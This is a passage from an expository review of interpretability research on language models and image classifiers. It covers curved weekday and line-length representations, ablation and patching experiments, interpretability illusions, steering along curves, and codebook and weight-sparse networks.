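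On practical tasks, SAEs have to compete with simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to control the language of Llama 3.1's answers. A simpler method, which used the difference between the model's average activity for different languages, scored 84.5, while the same approach applied to SAE feature strengths scored 42.3. The two methods changed different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

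## Two curved representations studied in detail: weekdays and line lengths

Scores for a whole dictionary average over thousands of entries, so they reveal little about what a network does with any one quantity. Two groups of researchers instead followed a few quantities through a language model in detail. One studied days of the week and months of the year, and the other studied how a model tracks the length of a line of text. Both groups knew the correct value for every input, as they would in a toy model, and both found that the model represented the values along a curve.

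### Features that cannot be split

Two numbers in a layer can vary without forming a single two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds, with one direction per breed, would never be active together. A feature that cannot be split either way is *irreducible*.

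A circle is irreducible. A point on it has coordinates (cos t, sin t), and if the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0, so the two are not independent. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because a circle looks the same from every angle.

Real activity isn't this tidy, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, in bits, at the rotation that makes this smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around one straight line. A feature is a good candidate for being irreducible if the first score is high and the second is low. For days of the week in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5%.

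Sparse autoencoders tend to cover a curved feature with many similar entries, so the researchers looked for candidates by grouping the entries of existing autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed the activity from one group at a time and examined the result with PCA. In GPT-2, days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined scores. Another way of combining the scores put months 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

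The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, which makes the full shape more like a cone. Engels and colleagues did not know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Such shapes may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the method may miss them.

### Calendar arithmetic

A circle would be a convenient way to store weekdays for a model that has to add days and wrap around at the end of the week. Engels and colleagues tested three models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is", using every combination of starting day and an interval of one to seven days. They ran a similar test with months.

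| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing among the possible answers would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles.

For the two larger models, the researchers tested whether the circle affects the answer. They fitted a probe that maps the activity at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. Then they replaced that point with the point for another day, such as Thursday, and set everything else in the layer's activity at that word to its average over all the prompts, so that later layers could get the day only from the position on the circle. In early layers, this moved the answer almost as far towards the one for Thursday as replacing the layer's entire activity did. When they tried points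 all over the plane, not just on the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

Intervening on the plane found with the sparse autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the model then scored the new answer 2.01 higher than the original, compared with 2.58 higher using a probe fitted directly to that layer. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the layer 8 probe had almost no effect. This suggests that the autoencoder's plane is less specific to one layer.

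Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) complicate this conclusion in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the models Engels and colleagues studied, adds months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, rather than by moving around a circle of twelve. Given "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

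Their main evidence came from taking the part of the activity that carried the result of a month question and inserting it into a prompt such as "3 + 5 =". In over 60% of cases the model then output the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the inserted activity gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

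The circle of months was present at the word "August" in every layer. The model does the addition at the end of the question, in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. The two studies are compatible if the circle represents the month named in the question and the model uses a different representation to add. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently.

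The addition itself uses a distributed code. It depends largely on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. Most of the 28 respond to sums at regular intervals, such as every fifth or tenth number. One responds to both 06:00 and 16:00. Neurons with the same interval together produce a vector whose angle gives the sum's position within that interval. The positions for several intervals together identify the sum, so no single neuron represents a sum such as 14.

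### Whether a circle counts as linear

The first version of the weekday paper started an argument about whether circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis, and much of the disagreement was about what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the definition in the toy-model paper had combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so the vectors of features present together add up, and a feature's vector gets longer in the same direction as the feature gets stronger.

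A circle contradicts the first claim but can satisfy the second. Each point on it defines a ray from zero, and a stronger "Tuesday" lies further out along the Tuesday ray. Engels and colleagues accept this, saying that their features are linear because each one lies in a flat, low-dimensional space, and non-linear only because that space has more than one dimension.

Olah considers the second claim much more important, because the usual way of reading weights depends on it. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a later neuron's weights point in Wednesday's direction. By the w·d rule, its weighted sum is 1 for Wednesday and cos 51.4° = 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday. With a bias of −0.62, it responds only to Wednesday. The usual reading works here, provided the interpreter knows how much the seven directions overlap.

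The same weekday activity could be one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional ones, and evidence could help decide between these descriptions. Olah suggested that continuity would favour the first. If the model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous quantity.

### A ring or seven spokes

Engels and colleagues had tried a similar test in Mistral. Phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved the activity slightly towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, but reached a different conclusion.

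Clock times moved the activity by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did. The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activity halfway towards the next day. The hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model does represent the time of day, but it seems to do so outside the ring.

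The spaces between days don't seem to represent uncertainty about which day it is, either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activity stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards along it. Ordinary web text didn't fill the spaces either, once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words that was common to all seven days.

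They also moved the activity around the ring at a constant speed in layer 2 and measured the effect on a much later layer. The later layer's activity changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, much like the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found between prompts. Making the same movement close to the output changed the model's predictions more smoothly. A smooth response late in the network is therefore weak evidence of a continuous representation.

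Weekdays thus seem to combine properties that people often treat as opposites. The code is distributed over many neurons and the days are arranged in a circle, but the model appears to use seven separate states. Part of the step-like response came from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, and researchers don't yet know exactly what low sensitivity implies about a representation. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states, because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues did not test a quantity such as colour, where intermediate values are common.

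### Counting the characters in a line

Line length takes many more values than the day of the week. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line breaks. It receives a sequence of tokens, without their lengths or an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts these line breaks.

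In the main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should start a new line. If the sentence were about element 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The model first estimates how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Several attention heads in the first layer attend to that line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. Before the switch, its output indicates a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. Afterward, it indicates about 40, adjusted for the length of the recent tokens. Other heads switch at other points. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the direction differs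 between heads, so the sum of their outputs follows a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activity for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the averages. The averages lay along a twisting curve within those six dimensions.

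A linear probe for the count had already reached an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't prove that the count lies along a straight line, because points on a curve can give an equally high score. For example, if points are spread evenly along a half circle, with t running from −π/2 to π/2, a linear fit that predicts t from the single coordinate sin t has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986.

Two experiments showed that the model uses this curve. Removing the dimensions that contain it made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also subtracted the average activity for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

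Outside researchers can't examine Claude's activity, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026) worked with a similar spiral of character counts in the openly available Llama 3.1 8B. That model is less accurate, misplacing line breaks by 13.5 characters on average across line widths up to 300.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The count is useful only in comparison with the line width, which the model has to work out from earlier lines. The model represents this width at each line break, on a second curve much like the first. An attention head then compares the count with the width.

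The head's score is a dot product of a query and a key, so if the count and the width were single numbers along a line, the score would be their product. A count of 45 would score 2,250 against a width of 50, where the edge is close, and 4,500 against a width of 100, where the edge is far away. No threshold on the product could detect the edge for every width.

On a circle, the head can rotate one value against the other. Suppose a value of n lies at an angle of 2n degrees, so that 150 values cover 300 degrees, and the head turns every count forward by 10 degrees. The score is then

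cos(2·width − 2·count − 10°),

which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the count is 5 below the width, whatever the width is.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. Before one such head's weights act, the directions for a character count and the same line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

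One such head is not enough, because its output is similar for 5 and for 17 characters remaining. The model uses several, each with a different offset. One head's output varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and another's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs separates all the values from 0 to 20, and a plane captures 92% of its variance.

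Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to predict. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other to test whether the next word is longer than the space left. If it is, a line break is due. The researchers derived such a rule from average activity in three dimensions and applied it to real text. It scored an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error arises because the model can't always predict the next word.

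### Fooling the count

If the account of the counting heads is right, it should be possible to disrupt them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a new section in listings of code changes. They inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to both the "@@" and the real line break, and the model stopped predicting a new line.

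The researchers call this a "visual illusion", after drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. They also tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. A few lowered it a great deal, and most of these occur in code or as separators. The pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away also tended to affect the prediction more.

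This failure is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used the mechanism to predict it before observing it. It also shows that the curve represents the model's estimate of the count, which can differ from the true count.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues had first described the count as a set of separate features. In a dictionary of ten million features, they found ten that respond to the position in the line. Two of them were active at the word "called" in the example, one that responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and one that responds to counts of about 45 to 65. Features for later positions cover wider ranges, just as number-sensitive cells in brains cover wider ranges for larger numbers.

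The list and the curve describe the same activity. If fᵢ(c) is the strength of feature i at count c, and dᵢ is its direction, then the point on the curve for count c is

p(c) ≈ f₁(c)d₁ + f₂(c)d₂ + … + f₁₀(c)d₁₀.

The activity rebuilt from the ten features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The curve and the features also describe the same computation. An attention head's weights act linearly, so rotating the curve gives the same result as rotating each of the ten directions and adding them back together.

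The agreement depends on keeping the graded strengths. If each feature were only on or off, and at most two neighbours were active at once, ten features could distinguish only 19 stretches of the line, ten with one feature active and nine with two. So the finite-list claim holds reasonably well here, but treating the features as on or off would discard most of the information about the count.

The list is easier to discover. Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and substitutions and made little progress, because they didn't know that the model represents the count and the width separately, and the width only at line breaks. The dictionary revealed both facts without anyone having to suspect them first. But dozens of its features looked vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with known line widths.

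The researchers call the main disadvantage of the list a "complexity tax". If ten features cover the counts and another ten cover the widths, comparing them involves 100 pairs of features for each attention head, each pair with its own weight. An interpreter who studied the pairs one by one might never notice that they add up to a rotation. The curve makes the rotation obvious, but finding the curve took much more of the researchers' time and required a quantity they could measure.

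It is less clear whether the ten features are the one correct way to divide the counts. Dictionaries of three sizes divided them in much the same way, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the features a natural starting point. A closed circle has no such point, which may be one reason autoencoders can keep dividing a circle more finely. But they also found three features that cover about the same counts and respond differently depending on the line width.

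### Why circles and ripples arise

GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but can't use it for arithmetic, so a shape that looks designed for a task may have another origin. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to patterns in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, relative to how common each word is, March and April appear together about as often as September and October.

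Their theory applies to word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words appear together. Earlier work had shown that these models in effect build a table with an entry for each pair of words,

M ≈ log(P(i and j together) / (P(i)·P(j))),

and keep the strongest patterns in it, which are its top eigenvectors. If the entries for months depend only on the gap between them, moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the year. The slowest wave completes one cycle per year and comes as a sine and a cosine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Waves with two or more cycles per year add ripples in further dimensions.

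The ripples can be large. In the tables Karkada and colleagues examined, the association between words falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. For a finely divided cycle, their formula makes the strength of the nth wave proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets how slowly the association fades. Even when it fades very slowly, the first wave accounts for at most 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance, so a flat plot of the circle would leave out at least 39%. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral weave up and down in a third dimension, which the original two-dimensional plots did not show.

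Linear probes work on curved codes because a weighted sum of the waves can approximate a straight ramp. A probe can therefore recover a year or a latitude from the waves, and using more waves makes the estimate more accurate.

Karkada and colleagues then removed from their table every entry that paired two months, and the months still formed a circle. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and a month's links to those words are enough to place it in the year. The theory doesn't cover how a language model changes these vectors as it processes text, but its predictions matched activity inside language models well.

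The shape depends on the number of dimensions available as well as on text statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders with a ReLU on twelve features correlated in a cycle, like months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs. With twelve, each feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others, and the circle disappeared.

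Character counts need a different explanation, since they are not words and rarely appear in text. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve of counts is a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and placing all the counts along a single line. On a line, neighbouring counts would either be too close to tell apart or need vectors of very different lengths. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbours distinct and all the vectors similar in length.

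This compromise produces ripples as well. Consider the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2,

which winds through four dimensions. The cosine between two points an angle θ apart is (cos θ + cos 2θ)/2. It starts at 1, falls to −0.56 at about 104 degrees, and climbs back to 0 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues saw this rise and fall, which they call "ringing", in the real activity. They also got it from a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled all the others.

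Another advantage of a curve made of waves is that a linear map can slide it along itself. In the example, rotating the first pair of coordinates by some angle and the second pair by twice that angle moves every point forward along the curve by the same amount. The heads that detect the edge of the line need this operation, and most curves with equally sharp bends would not allow it.

### Concepts with no natural order

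Researchers chose weekdays and character counts partly because their values have an obvious order. For the decisive tests, they could average the activity for each value, check whether the averages followed that order, and swap one value for another. They can't test concepts such as "justice" or "sarcasm" in the same way, because there is no agreed scale on which to place each example.

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. The values don't need an order. The set may be a single value, as for a landmark that is either mentioned or not, a family tree of categories, or a continuous range. If similar values have similar directions, their theory predicts that distances along the manifold will match distances in the concept. In GPT-2, the order of twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their calendar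 order.

The theory is much weaker for separate values, such as dog breeds, because its main result concerns continuous paths and no such paths connect separate values. Almost any arrangement would meet the more basic requirement that each value has its own direction. To test more than that, researchers would need distances from another source, such as people's judgements of how similar two breeds are. Karkada and colleagues note that other researchers have found geometric structure for hierarchies of categories, but that this structure is still unexplained.

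We can't tell from these two cases how common curved features are. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that their results were unusually clear because the model is so good at breaking lines. For the parts of the task that depended on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", they found no curve that simplified the explanation and relied entirely on the list of features.

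## Experiments that change a network's activity or its training

The studies of weekdays and line lengths were convincing largely because the researchers changed the networks' activity and checked whether the output changed. Most of the earlier evidence came from observing networks without altering them, and a unit's activity can correlate closely with a concept without affecting the network's output. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when a photograph contains a dog, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe could detect dogs perfectly from this neuron, yet the network would behave the same without it.

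*Position* sorts claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: what goes together, what happens when someone changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Its main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activity, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activity produces more refusals, the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result proves researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new tricks for getting round refusals.

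Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a unit or direction and tests whether the network still works without it. Patching copies activity from one run into another and tests whether that activity carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Steering adds a direction to the activity and tests whether this is enough to change the output. Each method can mislead. If either of two neurons can supply a signal, removing one has no effect, even though the network uses both. Steering can change the output by activating a neuron that was inactive on the original input.

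### Do selective neurons matter more?

In an early test of this kind, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured how strongly each unit in an image classifier preferred one class:

selectivity = (average for its best class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two averages).

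A unit whose average activity is 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit active only for dogs scores 1. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to how much removing it harmed performance (correlation 0.095). In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. There was also no evidence that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and even that such units might harm performance. However, they measured selectivity only for whole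 classes and left open whether the result applied to features such as wheels or fur.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, reproduced the weak relation to overall accuracy but found large losses in particular classes. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points, so it would hardly have shown up in the earlier measure.

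For more than half the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of that may be noise, because the researchers picked the worst of 365 classes for each unit and had only 200 test images per class. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops, such as 50 points for waterfalls after they removed a unit that responds to waterfalls. Removing more selective units also tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class.

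These results support specialised units but not a strictly local code, because the bed unit helps the network recognise several kinds of room and each class depends on several units. Removing the five most useful units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a selective unit can show whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units to perform well. Answering the second question requires changing the training.

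### A patch that wakes an unused pathway

Researchers can use patching to test where a model stores a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activity. Then they run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activity with the saved activity. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the Eiffel Tower's location.

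With a distributed code, the researcher will usually want to patch one direction and leave everything else alone. If the two runs give activity vectors a and b, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activity is

b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Two neurons are enough to see how. Suppose the first has activity 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both, but later layers would answer "Paris" if it ever rose to 1. Then a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

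(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1),

and the model answers "Paris".

Neither neuron represents the location in a form the model normally uses. The first differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the answer, and the second could affect it but never varies. The direction v mixes the two neurons, so patching along v uses the difference in the first to activate the second. Patching either neuron alone would not change the answer, and neither would patching both, which gives (1, 0). An effect that appears when researchers patch one direction but disappears when they patch the whole component is therefore a warning sign.

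Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. They gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went to the store, and John handed some milk to" should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name and later heads use it to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carried this position by adjusting v until patching along it changed the answer as much as possible.

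They searched in an MLP and in the residual stream. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that contains neurons with a non-linear function. The residual stream is the running total of every component's output, which later layers take as input. They also repeated each patch without the part of the direction that doesn't affect later components.

| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the correct name | Answers reversed |
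|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the ignored part | 14% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the ignored part | 128% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 124% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, but the MLP direction fails them. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that later layers don't use, and patching the whole MLP doesn't reproduce that effect. The search could still find an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

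In a larger version of GPT-2, similar searches found directions that changed which fact the model recalled, and again the effect disappeared without the ignored part of each direction. For each such patch, a small edit to the MLP's weights has the same effect. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not appear to store it.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. An MLP often has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so some pattern of its activity can write almost any direction into the stream. The MLP also receives information from earlier layers, whether or not it uses it. An unused MLP between two communicating components is therefore likely to meet both conditions for the illusion. The argument is plausible, but they demonstrated the illusion in only two tasks.

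In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it, and that the examples found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups partly agree. Makelov and colleagues also thought the effect was strongest when the search overfitted a small dataset, and they used the same method successfully in the residual stream. They recommended searching where all the relevant information has to pass, such as the residual stream, and checking how a direction gets its effect as well as whether it has one.

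These precautions matter more once an interpreter gives up the separate-units claim, because a layer has a fixed number of neurons to test but infinitely many directions. A search over those directions can find one that produces the desired output by chance.

*Position* advises researchers to state exactly which quantity they want to know, which changes to the network would reveal it, and which other explanations would fit the same results. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available data, no analysis of that data can separate them. Removing a circuit (a set of connected units that performs a task) can show that it affects the network's behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that it is the only circuit that would pass the same test.

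The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original activity. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero. Many later studies use the average because zero may be an unusual value for a unit. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with those from older studies.

### Moving along a curve or in a straight line

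Steering usually assumes that a concept is a direction, so adding more of the direction produces more of the concept. But if a model stores a quantity along a curve, a straight path can pass through activity that the model never normally produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by asking Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four months after January?"

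For each possible answer, they averaged the activity in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To move the model from one answer to another, they replaced its activity with each of 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along the straight line between the same endpoints. They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from that curve over the whole path.

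| Task | Straying when steered along the curve | Straying when steered in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the model's preferred answer moved through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single value on the scale.

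The geometry of a circle explains much of this. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, so it does not strongly indicate any day. The midpoint between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, and the straight line approximates the curve reasonably well.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, choosing a sequence of normal outputs and searching for activity that would produce it. The activity they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. The match was much looser for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

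The approach also worked in two dimensions. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by wandering around it. They could then steer the model's position along either axis of the grid with little effect on its position along the other. In another network, which predicts video of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

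This is good evidence that the order of the values along the curve matters to the output, but weaker evidence that the model uses the curve as a continuous quantity. The curve passes through the average for every day, so a path from Monday to Thursday goes through Tuesday and Wednesday even if the model has only seven separate states. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, and Gupta and colleagues found that responses to weekday activity look smoother near the output. The two studies can therefore both be right about weekdays.

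The results also suggest that steering by adding a single feature's direction should work when a property varies only in degree. Wurgaft and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering had predictable effects when the concept lay along a direction.

When values lie on a curve, adding a new value leaves the old one in place. In the weekday example, adding Thursday's direction once to Monday's activity gives a weak result between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding it three times gets within 12 degrees of Thursday, but the activity is then more than twice its normal length. Adding an autoencoder entry that covers one stretch of the circle causes the same problem. Removing the old value first avoids it, and Gurnee and colleagues did this when they changed the character count.

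Wurgaft and colleagues attribute many of steering's known faults, such as incoherent text and side effects, to using the wrong geometry. Their experiments support this for ordered values that the model outputs directly as its next word. Refusal and flattery have no such ordered values, and nobody has yet shown that steering along a curve works better for them.

### Building discreteness into the network

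Researchers can train a network to be discrete rather than assume that it already is. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gives parts of the network a codebook, which is a fixed-size list of vectors. At each step, each of these parts compares its activity with the list, selects the few vectors closest in direction, and passes on only their sum. Further training adjusts both the vectors and the rest of the network so that the network can work with this restriction.

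Each entry is either in the sum or not, with no strength attached, so the method imposes on-or-off values as well as a finite list. It doesn't impose separate units, because each entry is still a pattern over many neurons. Even a short list can allow many states. For example, choosing 8 entries from 10,000 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations.

The researchers tried this on language models with up to 410 million parameters and on networks that tracked the state of a simple machine. The machine had many more states than the networks had neurons. Performance fell modestly. The researchers found entries for concepts such as negative emotions and months, and could change the topic of the generated text by switching entries on.

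The bracket experiments of Friedman and colleagues also replaced activity with entries from a list, but only after training, so the model could not adapt. Codebook training avoids this mismatch between the original model and a simplified version, because the model itself is trained to use the list entries. Its success shows that a language model can work with discrete activity, but not that ordinary models already do, since the extra training may have changed how the network computes.

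Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers with sparse connections on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many distributed patterns, so this method favors representing concepts in separate units. They also kept about three-quarters of the activity values at zero.

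To measure the gain in readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its error below a target, fixing the activity of each removed part at its average. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall error on code. Removing only these circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

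The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the position where the quotation has to close. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single non-zero weights in weight-sparse models have a meaning of their own, which is not true of the ordinary models it examined.

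Even these networks are not fully discrete. One circuit decides whether a list in the code closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. A later attention head applies a threshold to this measure to choose between the two endings. Treating the depth signal as on or off would hide both the method and its weakness. A long nested list can produce the same depth signal as a short flat one, because two opening brackets in ten tokens give the same average as one in five.

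Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that very long lists would cause the sparse model to make mistakes. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This is some evidence that sparse models can reveal mechanisms that ordinary models share, although two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

Some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, especially in the harder tasks. The quotation-mark circuit was unusually simple. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the core of the bracket circuit has 283. The parts of the bracket circuit left out of the simplified explanation have over a thousand more. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

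Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect this kind of model to match the most capable models.

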